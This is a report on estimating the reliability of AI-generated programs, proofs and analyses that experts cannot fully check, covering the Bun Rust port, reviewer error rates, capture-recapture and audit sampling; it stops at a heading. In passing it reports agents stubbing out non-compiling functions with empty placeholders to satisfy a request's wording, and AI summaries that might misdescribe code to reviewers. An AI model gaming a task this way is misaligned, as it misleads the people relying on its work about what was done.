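# Estimating the reliability of AI-generated results that experts cannot fully check

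## The gap between what AI produces and what experts can check

AI systems can now write programs, mathematical proofs and analyses faster than people can read them. Someone who wants to rely on such a result often cannot check all of it, and has to judge how likely it is to be right from limited evidence, such as a partial review, a passed test suite or the success of earlier work of the same kind. Estimating reliability means turning this evidence into a probability. Auditors and factory inspectors have always had to vouch for more than they could examine, but AI has considerably increased the share of work that people cannot check. In this report, the *result* is the work delivered, the *producer* is the AI system together with the people directing it, and the *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects the result, whether a person, a test suite or another AI system.

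### A million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Its creator, Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had recurred in Bun for years. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. At the peak, one engineer supervised about 64 copies of Claude working at once. On 14 May 2026, 11 days after the start, Sumner merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. He estimates that the computing cost around $165,000 and that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

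Sumner read "a lot of the code" himself, with the Zig and the Rust side by side, and relied on other checks for the rest. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself and were told to assume it was wrong. He also used Bun's own test suite, which does not depend on the language Bun is written in and makes about 1.39 million individual checks on one Linux system. He merged only when the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no test skipped or deleted.

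Some errors got through anyway. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and stopped working, and his team has fixed them all. One came from an assertion that looks nearly the same in both languages. Zig runs the code inside the assertion in every build of the program, but Rust leaves its version out of release builds, which removed a call the program needed. The true total is at least 19, since the list includes only regressions that somebody noticed. The count also comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. Willison (2026) offers some outside evidence. He searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it. That supports the claim that the port is in daily use, but a program people use every day can still have many errors.

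A careful reading would have taken roughly 1,300 to 2,700 hours for the Zig original alone and nearly twice that for the merged change. This estimate assumes sittings of about an hour, each covering 200 to 400 lines. An article on CMCrossroads, drawing on a case study by a vendor of review tools, advises against reviewing more than that at once. Conley, in a blog post, quotes a study of code review in which effectiveness dropped sharply after about an hour. Reviewers in that study who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while above 450 lines an hour, 87% of cases fell below average. Formal inspection, in which several people prepare separately and then go through the code together, is slower still. *Inspection rate*, a University of Washington teaching slide, puts a million lines at about 40 person-years.

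These rates are rough, and a mechanical translation is probably easier to read than new code. But even at five times the quicker rate, reading the original would take about 270 hours, slightly more than the 264 hours in the 11 days of the port.

### Whether the gap will widen

Bun is one project. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the same gap will open across the economy as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), because automation gets cheaper faster than verification does. They give each task two costs. In slightly simplified notation:

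cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

In the first equation, H is the complexity of the task, K is the available computing power, and A and P are the stocks of public and proprietary knowledge. Computing power and knowledge both grow quickly, so the cost falls. In the second, w is the expert's pay, t is the time it takes to learn the truth about an outcome, and S is the expert's experience. The delay t ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture investment, and experience grows only as fast as people can acquire it. Hiring a more experienced expert may not help, because verification becomes more expensive if pay rises faster than experience.

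Catalini and colleagues count a task as automatable when automating it costs less than the going wage, and as verifiable when checking it costs less than the check is worth. Their "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that are automatable minus the share that are verifiable. This gap would be zero even if nobody could verify anything agents did, provided that agents could do one half of all tasks and humans could verify only the other half. Catalini and colleagues therefore also track the share of tasks that are both automatable and verifiable.

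In their model, firms keep deploying AI even as the gap widens. A firm that skips the check keeps the savings while others bear much of the loss, so firms buy too little verification. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which presents another economic model, shows that owners may instead buy too much verification if the stock of AI capacity is fixed and firms face no common risk. In that case, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification also raises welfare in that model.

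The larger weakness is the verification equation, which Catalini and colleagues assume and do not measure. Much checking may not need an expert's time. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument, including an argument that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it must do. De Moura (2026), who created the proof assistant Lean, takes nearly the opposite view of the economics. He argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that cost was always the obstacle to proving software correct and that AI is removing it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives an example of how much work such proofs used to take. Proving 8,700 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, the Zig version of Bun would have needed more than 1,200 person-years. If AI writes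 the proofs and a computer checks them, most of that human labor is no longer needed.

Catalini and colleagues partly answer this objection through how they define verification. Once a check becomes mechanical, their model counts it as execution, and only what machines cannot check remains human verification. This keeps the model consistent, but it also makes verification scarce partly by definition, and the question becomes how much is left for humans to check. For software with an exact specification, that may become quite small, though someone still has to write the specification, as de Moura accepts. Fahn and Li, writing about AI in organisations, point out that strategy, policy analysis and consulting have no formal specification to check against. The objection therefore looks strong for mathematics and well-specified software but weak for most office work.

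Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, accepts this gap and proposes closing it by having agents, instead of humans, review the code that agents write. Catalini and colleagues expect this to produce false confidence, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the AI that produced the work.

### What reliability means

The *reliability* of a result is the probability that a result of a stated kind, made and checked in a stated way, is correct for its intended use. This probability describes a class of results, because a particular program either contains a given bug or does not. The reliability of Sumner's port, for example, is the share of ports that would be correct for their intended use, among all those that someone might make the way he made his and that pass the same checks.

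This is why the question "is this system reliable?" can't be answered without specifying the task, the model version, the checker and the intended use. Translating Bun line by line, with the original at hand and a large test suite in place, is a different task from designing a new feature with neither, so the reliability estimate changes. Sumner used a pre-release version of a model called Claude Fable 5, and another version may make different mistakes. A checker that ran only debug builds would have missed the vanishing assertion, because it did no harm in them. A result can also be good enough for one use but not another. When Sumner merged the port he was, in his words, "not yet confident enough to release it". Releasing the same code to the public exposes more people to any errors in it.

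A class of cases can be defined too narrowly to be useful for estimating reliability. The class of ports of Bun to Rust by this model with these checks has only one member, and a rate can't be estimated from a single case. Any estimate has to pool cases that differ somewhat. Deciding which cases to pool is a judgement, and two careful people may decide differently.

A result may also be correct and still fail to answer the question someone asked. During the port, Sumner wanted every module to compile, and the agents began replacing the functions that would not compile with empty placeholders. That would have met the wording of his request but defeated its purpose. The port also faithfully copied an off-by-one error from the Zig code. The line was a correct translation, but it was still a bug in a project meant to make Bun more stable.

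Whether anyone understands the result is also a separate question. Sumner thinks that anyone who understood the old code will understand the new code, because the translation is so literal. If so, that understanding survived even though nobody read every line. By contrast, a proof could have only valid steps and establish exactly the theorem wanted without any mathematician being able to explain why it works. This would not make the proof less likely to be correct, but it would make it harder to repair, extend or check again. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) adds that whoever writes an argument does the work of structuring it once, while each later reader who wants to verify it has to do the work of reconstructing it.

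### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a checker accepts a result. How likely is the result to be correct? The answer depends on three quantities. The *base rate*, b, is the share of results that are correct before any check. Let s be the share of correct results that the checker accepts; the remainder, 1 − s, is the *false rejection rate*. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the share of wrong results that the checker lets through. Then

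P(correct given accepted) = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all results that are correct and accepted. The denominator is that share plus the share that are wrong but accepted.

Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct results (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.20). In 2,000 pieces of routine work, of which 70% are correct, it accepts 1,330 of the 1,400 correct ones and 120 of the 600 wrong ones. An accepted result is then correct with probability 1,330/1,450, or about 0.92. In 2,000 attempts at hard problems, of which only 5% are correct, the same checker accepts 95 of the 100 correct attempts and 380 of the 1,900 wrong ones. The probability that an accepted result is correct falls to 95/475, or 0.20, even though the checker's error rates are the same.

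With s held at 0.95, the probability that an accepted result is correct varies like this:

| Base rate | f = 0.20 | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.996 |
| 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

Nearly all the possible improvement would come from lowering f, the share of wrong results the checker accepts. A checker that never rejected a correct result would raise the 0.20 in the bottom row only to 0.21. For an accepted result on the hard problems to have a 0.95 probability of being correct, f would have to fall to about 0.0026, or one in every 380 wrong results.

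Lowering f costs money. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how thoroughly to check the result. Light checking catches conspicuous errors, but catching more takes independent recomputation or an outside expert, at rising cost. The calculation above also uses the same f for routine and hard work. Wrong answers to hard problems are probably harder to spot, in which case the true figure for hard problems is below 0.20.

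The look of a result is no longer much help in estimating b, s and f. Length and polish used to be a rough sign of effort, as Fahn and Li observe, but AI has made both easy to produce. To estimate f for expert reviewers, someone can give them material with known errors and count the ones they miss. An *audit*, a careful check of a random sample, directly estimates how many of the accepted results are wrong, without using the formula. Some problems have a quick mathematical check, as when multiplying two numbers confirms that they are the factors of a third. Another AI system can check everything for little money, but it may go wrong on the same cases as the producer. Machine-checked proof brings f close to zero for the exact statement proved, but it doesn't show whether that was the right statement to prove. The record of earlier delegated work is the natural source for b, as long as the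 new task resembles the old ones. If the producer tries many candidates against one checker, or trains against it, an f measured beforehand may be far too low, because the candidates that pass include whatever that checker tends to miss.

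## How many errors expert reviewers find

### Errors planted in medical papers

When the checker is a person, the false acceptance rate depends mostly on how many of the errors that person notices. Godlee and two colleagues (1998) measured this at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, by adding eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two. Smith (1997), in *Peer review*, an editorial that discusses the study, reports that nobody found more than five and that 16% found none. Godlee mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a difference. One group did not know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

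*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial that sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers the same three papers. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found on average 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

The trial also tested whether training helps (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*). One group attended a one-day workshop after the first paper, another worked through a package at home, and a third had no training. On the second paper, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. *Impact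 of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no effect on review quality, though results varied a lot between trials.

These counts may understate what reviewers can find. One reviewer of a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some reviewers stopped once they had found enough to reject a paper. Three fatal flaws are enough for a journal's decision, but not for repairing a program that someone will then run, because any error the reviewer didn't list stays in the program.

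Other features of the trial probably made reviewers look better than they are. Fewer than half of those assessed for the trial were eligible and agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed. Reviewers also don't seem to do better with errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

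A reviewer can miss six of nine errors and still reject the paper, so the share of errors missed differs from f, the share of wrong results accepted. On the second paper in Schroter's trial, 76% of untrained reviewers recommended rejection, so f was at most 0.24 for a paper with nine major errors. Reviewers are much more likely to accept a result with a single serious error. If a reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting that error, f is 0.7. With a base rate of 0.70 and s at 0.95, the reviewer's approval then raises the probability that the result is correct only from 0.70 to 0.76.

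Using more reviewers helps, since three would all miss such an error with a probability of about 0.34 (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) if their misses are independent. Choosing better reviewers also helps. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first of Schroter's papers. If the reviewers had all been equally good and had found each error independently, the standard deviation could not have been above about 1.4. Some reviewers are therefore much better than others, and choosing them by measured performance may help more than a day of training.

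### Reviewing code and AI output

Programmers miss a large share of errors too. In *A Controlled Experiment in Program Testing and Code Walkthroughs/Inspections*, Myers (1978) gave experienced professionals a short program with 15 known errors. Teams that went through the code together found a little over a third of the errors on average. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) reports that peer review in general catches about 60% of defects, with individual studies ranging from 31% to 93%.

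The 60% is probably too high. Myers knew how many errors his program had, but industrial studies usually have to divide the defects found in review by all the defects found so far, which leaves out the ones still in the program. A review will therefore seem more effective if the team stops looking for defects early.

Errors in AI output are also harder to catch because people tend to accept automated suggestions even when they could have seen that they were wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists answered correctly 82% of the time when the rating was right, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

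Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect with a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

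*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023) found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported putting less critical thought into the task, but this is only a correlation based on self-reports.

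All of these tasks were short, so the percentages may not apply to a program of a million lines. But they suggest that an f measured on human work will be too low for AI work, at least if the reviewer sees the AI's answer before forming a view.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Suppose a review finds 25 errors. Anyone who wants to rely on the result needs to know how many remain, and there are two common ways to estimate this.

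Error seeding applies the *BMJ* method to work in progress. Someone plants S errors in a result and gives it to a reviewer, who finds s of them along with n real ones. The share s/S estimates the reviewer's detection rate. Dividing n by that rate gives an estimate of all the real errors:

total ≈ n × S / s

A reviewer who finds 8 of 20 planted errors has a detection rate of 40%. If the same reviewer finds 30 real errors, the estimated total is 30/0.4, or 75, of which 45 have not been found.

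Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones, because people can only plant errors they can think of. An engineer who knew enough to plant the Bun port's vanishing assertion, for example, would probably have searched the code for it already. The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find, so it probably overstates the detection rate and understates the number of remaining errors.

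Capture-recapture needs no planted errors. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see how many of a second catch already have marks. For errors, two reviewers work separately on the same result. The first finds a errors, the second finds b, and c of these are the same. The first reviewer has found c of the second reviewer's b errors, so the first reviewer's detection rate is about c/b. Dividing a by that rate gives

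total ≈ a × b / c

If a = 20, b = 15 and c = 10, the first reviewer found 10 of the second's 15 errors, a rate of two-thirds. The estimated total is 20 × 15/10 = 30. Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different errors, so about 5 are left. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. By a standard formula, its standard error is about 3.4, so the number left could easily be anywhere from zero to about 11.

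A larger problem is that some errors are hard for everyone. Take a program with 40 errors, of which 20 are easy and 20 are hard. Each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding an easy error and a 10% chance of finding a hard one. On average they will find:

| | Errors | First reviewer | Second reviewer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 18 | 13 |

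The formula gives 18 × 18/13, or about 25 errors in total. The reviewers have found 23 different errors and missed 17, nearly all of them hard, but the formula implies that they missed only 2.

More generally, let p be the chance that a reviewer finds a given error, and suppose it is the same for both reviewers. The estimate is then roughly the true total multiplied by (average p)² / (average of p²). This fraction is 1 when all errors are equally hard to find and less than 1 otherwise. In the example it is about 0.62. The two reviewers have *shared errors*, meaning they go wrong on the same cases more often than they would by chance. The formula treats their agreement as evidence of thoroughness, so its estimate is too low.

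The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security holes and the other only for arithmetic mistakes, their findings will overlap very little, even if each finds nearly all the errors they look for. In software, however, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand et al., 2000) found that these models generally underestimate the number of defects, and it recommends at least four inspectors.

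A high estimate is therefore a good reason to hold a result back, but a low estimate is only a weak reason to trust the result. This also applies when the two reviewers are AI systems that search papers for errors, especially if they are copies of the same model.

### The refereeing of the Kepler proof

Expert review can find deep errors. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, newspapers reported that he had solved a problem more than 350 years old. The proof was extremely difficult, but specialists could read it. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts that a reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair.

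Expert referees could not fully check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. Hales announced the proof in 1998. Part of it was the work of his student Samuel Ferguson, and it came to about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after four years, Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, wrote to Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem".

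The 99% figure is hard to interpret. It reflects the referees' confidence and is not a measured rate, because they had no set of similar proofs from which to calculate how often such a proof turns out to be right. It also covers both the text they could read and the calculations they could not certify, so it told readers little about whether the programs were correct. The *Annals* still published the proof in 2005.

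In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to write out the proof so that a proof assistant could check every step, including the calculations. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) describes the project, which finished in 2014. The team had reorganised the argument first, so the computer never checked the proof that the referees had read. *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and colleagues, 2010) lists errors in the original proof, none of which invalidated the theorem.

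The referees were therefore right about the theorem, even though the text still had mistakes after four years of refereeing. That doesn't tell us whether 99% was the right number, since the result would also fit an estimate of 80%. For AI-written proofs, the effort of checking may matter more than the percentage, because twelve specialists spent four years on one proof without finishing, and AI systems can produce long arguments much faster than that. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, also in Live Science, is relaxed about proofs that nobody understands as a whole. He points to papers with 20 authors in which each author understands only their own part. But at least one person understands each part of such a paper, and nobody could say that of Hales's calculations.

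### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators also have to approve things they can't fully check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so US law lets it authorise the manufacturer's employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX this way. The aircraft had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

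The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel convened by the FAA, found that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. Part of the reason, according to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), was that key FAA officials did not know Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development and let it act at lower speeds. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about that test, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

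The Boeing 737 MAX as a whole was too complex for the FAA to check, so the agency relied on Boeing to say which parts needed attention. Boeing's employees knew the most about the aircraft, but their company wanted it approved. MCAS was a small function that an FAA engineer with all the facts could have understood, so the case is only partly an example of technology being too complex for its regulators.

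Something similar can happen when an AI system writes both a program and the summary that a reviewer reads. If the summary describes an early version, or leaves out the part that changed, the reviewer may approve code they have never seen. This can happen without any intent to deceive. But we can't infer from the MAX how often AI summaries are wrong in this way. The cases also differ because a reviewer of AI-written code usually has all of the code available, whereas the FAA's engineers never received some of the information they needed.

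### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999, the UK Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, often wrongly, the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible and prosecuted many of them. The first volume of the public inquiry's report (2025) concludes that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Flinders reports in *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that the government introduced legislation in 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid around £1.73 billion in redress to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

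This was easier because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. If a defendant does, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history of this rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required a prosecutor who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault did not affect the record. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and the presumption has applied since the repeal took effect in 2000.

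The presumption rests on the fact that most computers work most of the time, but prosecutors pick the accounts where something looks wrong, and a software fault can be the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches send in accounts. The software creates a false shortfall in 10 of them, and theft creates a real one in another 20. The software is right for 99.9% of the branches, yet a third of the shortfalls are false. A court that trusts the computer because it is nearly always right is relying on its accuracy across all accounts, when it needs the accuracy among accounts that show a shortfall.

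Defendants were also badly placed to rebut the presumption, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of faults, and a person accused of stealing from one branch could not see that others had the same problem. Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 how anyone could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system behind it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

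The presumption was still in force during that debate. A month earlier, Baroness Chakrabarti had proposed bringing back section 69 and then withdrawn her amendment. Her new version would have abolished the presumption and required rules of court to give a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The peers who spoke expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, which would improve the procedure but leave the presumption in place. Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

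Restoring section 69 would be difficult for the government in practice because almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice notes that the section might now cover text messages and emails. The ministry would rather limit any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI, and exclude material that a device merely records. The new rules would then cover an AI analysis of a suspect's accounts but not a photograph.

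Horizon was ordinary software written by people, so the case is not evidence of how often AI systems make mistakes. The convictions also depended on what the Post Office chose to disclose, which has little to do with complexity. But AI evidence could be harder to contest than evidence from Horizon. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, which helped branch operators who sued the Post Office to show in 2019 that the system was at fault. Someone who wants to challenge a one-off analysis by an AI system may have no such log to ask for.

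## What a random sample can and cannot show

Someone who gets thousands of similar results from an AI system can build a record of its errors by checking some of the results at random, while someone who gets a single analysis may have no such record. This kind of audit doesn't require understanding how the system works, and a few hundred checks are often enough. It is much less useful when errors are very rare, or when everything depends on one large result.

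### Samples with few errors or none

Suppose a share p of a large batch of results is wrong. A result drawn at random is correct with probability 1 − p, so n results drawn at random are all correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, then 299 results will all be correct slightly less than 5% of the time. An auditor who checks 299 results and finds nothing wrong can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. For any other rate, the auditor needs an n for which

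(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean checks. The rule of three gives a quick approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so showing that the error rate is below p takes about 3/p clean checks. Conversely, n clean checks support an error rate of at most about 3/n. The size of the batch hardly matters, so 299 clean checks are enough to show an error rate below 1% in ten thousand results or in ten million.

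The 95% means that if the error rate were 1% or more, an audit of this size would come out clean at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this batch's error rate is below 1%, because that also depends on how likely a rate below 1% was before the audit. If every earlier batch from the same producer had an error rate of about 1.5%, a clean sample could well be luck.

When the auditor does find errors, the upper limit is the error rate at which a sample would contain that many errors or fewer only 5% of the time. One error in 299 checks gives an upper limit of about 1.6%, and two errors give 2.1%. To support a limit of 1%, the auditor would have needed 473 checks with one error or 628 with two. The auditor has to choose the sample size beforehand, because someone who draws a new sample of 299 whenever an error turns up, and reports only the first clean one, will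 eventually get a clean sample even from a bad batch.

When the auditor finds more than about 30 errors, a simpler formula works. For x errors, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from roughly x − 1.96√x to x + 1.96√x. For example, 40 errors in 2,000 checks give an estimated error rate of 2%, with an interval from 1.4% to 2.6%.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Factories use the same arithmetic to decide whether to accept a delivery. In acceptance sampling, the inspector decides in advance how many items to check and how many errors to tolerate. If the sample has more errors than that, the inspector rejects the whole batch. The operating characteristic curve of such a plan gives the probability that a batch passes at each true error rate. Here are some points on the curves of two plans:

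| True error rate | 299 checks, no errors allowed | 628 checks, up to 2 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Both plans accept 5% of the batches that have an error rate of 1%. But the plan with 299 checks also rejects about a quarter of the batches with an error rate of 0.1%, because a single error in the sample is enough to reject a batch. The larger plan rejects only 3% of those batches but requires slightly more than twice as many checks. A buyer who mostly receives good work may find the extra checks cheaper than sending so much of it back.

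After a rejection, someone has to check the whole batch or have the producer redo it. Correcting only the errors in the sample barely lowers the batch's error rate. If a sample of 299 from a batch of 10,000 has three errors, the batch probably has about 100, so fixing those three leaves most of the errors in place.

### Which results to check

In a simple random sample, most of the checks go to whatever kind of result is most common. Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 results are routine and 1,000 are hard. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 40 hard ones. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the results into groups and draws from each group separately, for example 200 routine results and 200 hard ones. If 1 of the routine results and 20 of the hard ones are wrong, the error rates are 0.5% and 10%, and the overall rate is

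0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

The overall estimate has to weight each group's error rate by the group's share of the batch. Dividing all 21 errors by all 400 checks would give 5.25%, more than three times too high, because hard results make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the batch. For someone with a hard problem, the 10% error rate among hard results is a better guide than the average. Evaluators can group results by type of task, length or an AI system's own confidence in them.

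An auditor can also sample results in proportion to what an error in each would cost. Financial auditors do this when they give every dollar on the books the same chance of selection, so larger payments are more likely to be chosen. Suppose an error would cost $100 in each of 9,900 results and $100,000 in each of the other 100. A simple random sample of 299 would include about three of the expensive results. With cost-weighted sampling, about 272 of the 299 draws would select expensive results, many of them more than once, and the auditor would check roughly 93 of the 100. If the auditor finds no errors in the 299 draws, the zero-error bound gives 95% confidence that less than 1% of the total amount at risk is in wrong results.

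This only works if someone knows beforehand how much harm an error would do. That is often the hardest part with software, because a small function can do great damage, as MCAS did in the Boeing 737 MAX.

### One result with many parts

All of this assumes many separate results. When there is only one long result, checking a small random sample of its claims can reveal errors if they are common, but will probably miss a single false claim. Suppose an auditor checks 500 randomly chosen claims from a report that contains 10,000. If 50 of the 10,000 are false, the auditor has about a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance of finding it is 5%, because the auditor checks 5% of the claims. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 9,500 claims.

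How much this matters depends on how the losses combine. If the 10,000 claims are separate product descriptions in a catalogue, each false description annoys one customer, so the total loss is roughly proportional to the error rate, which a sample can estimate well. But in a proof with 10,000 steps, one false step can leave the theorem unproved, so knowing that 99% of the steps are right hardly helps.

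In a simple model, each of the 10,000 steps has the same small chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The whole proof then has a 95% chance of being right only if each step's chance of error is at most about 1 in 195,000. Showing such a low rate at 95% confidence would take around 584,000 checks that find no errors, about 58 times as many as the proof has steps. The model is somewhat too strict, since mathematicians can repair many wrong steps, such as those in Hales's original proof. But checking a sample doesn't show whether the errors it missed can be repaired.

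Programs fall in between, because many bugs affect only one feature. A random 5% of the lines in Sumner's port of Bun would have contained about one of its 19 known regressions on average, with a 38% chance of containing none. Some errors also aren't in any single part. Two functions can each be correct on their own, but one returns a length in metres and the other uses it as feet. A report can contain only true claims but omit one that would change its conclusion. An auditor who checks parts one at a time will miss these errors even after checking every part.

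Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out what a clean partial check implies about a whole AI-written report. Some reports in their model have only true claims. The others have N claims, of which k are false. An auditor checks n claims at random, never makes a mistake, and accepts the report if all n are true. The auditor then accepts a report with false claims with probability

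f = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y items from x. This is the false acceptance rate, and s is 1 because the auditor never rejects a correct report. With these values, the formula for a passed check gives the probability that an accepted report is correct, which Bańka and Chudziak call the predictive value of a pass. If 2 of 40 claims are false and the auditor checks 5, f is about 0.76. With a base rate of 0.5, acceptance then raises the probability that the report is correct only to 0.57.

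The same formula gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen predictive value. If the base rate is 0.5 and every unreliable report contains two false claims, a predictive value of 0.8 requires checking 5 claims in a report of 10, but 40 in a report of 80. A predictive value of 0.9 requires checking 7 and 53 claims, respectively. The number of checks therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the report. The right target depends on the stakes. If accepting a bad report does nine times as much harm as accepting a good one does good, the reader should accept a report only when the predictive value is at least 0.9.

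Bańka and Chudziak also assembled artificial reports from claims in FEVEROUS and FEVER, two public collections whose labels show whether the evidence supports each claim, and simulated 20 random audits of each report. On FEVEROUS, with five checks and two false claims, lengthening the reports from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of unreliable reports that passed from 22% to 88%, and the predictive value fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Going from 3 checks to 10 helped a little, raising the predictive value from 0.55 to 0.67 for reports with 80 claims, five of them false. When a fifth of the claims were false at every length, lengthening the reports lowered the predictive value only from 0.82 to 0.76.

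These simulations treated the labels as a perfect auditor's judgments, so their results were nearly guaranteed and mainly confirm that the formula is right. As Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge, they did not test reports written by language models, or human or automatic checkers, and real claims differ in importance and may have correlated errors.

Their model also keeps the base rate at 0.5 for reports of every length, which probably overstates the reliability of long ones. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, a report with 10 claims has a 90% chance of being fully correct, and one with 80 claims has a 45% chance. Checking five of the 80 claims and finding no errors raises the 45% to only 47%, because it doesn't change the chance of error in the other 75. Clean checks are more informative when the error rate is unknown, because they are then evidence that it is low.

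### Failures too rare to test for

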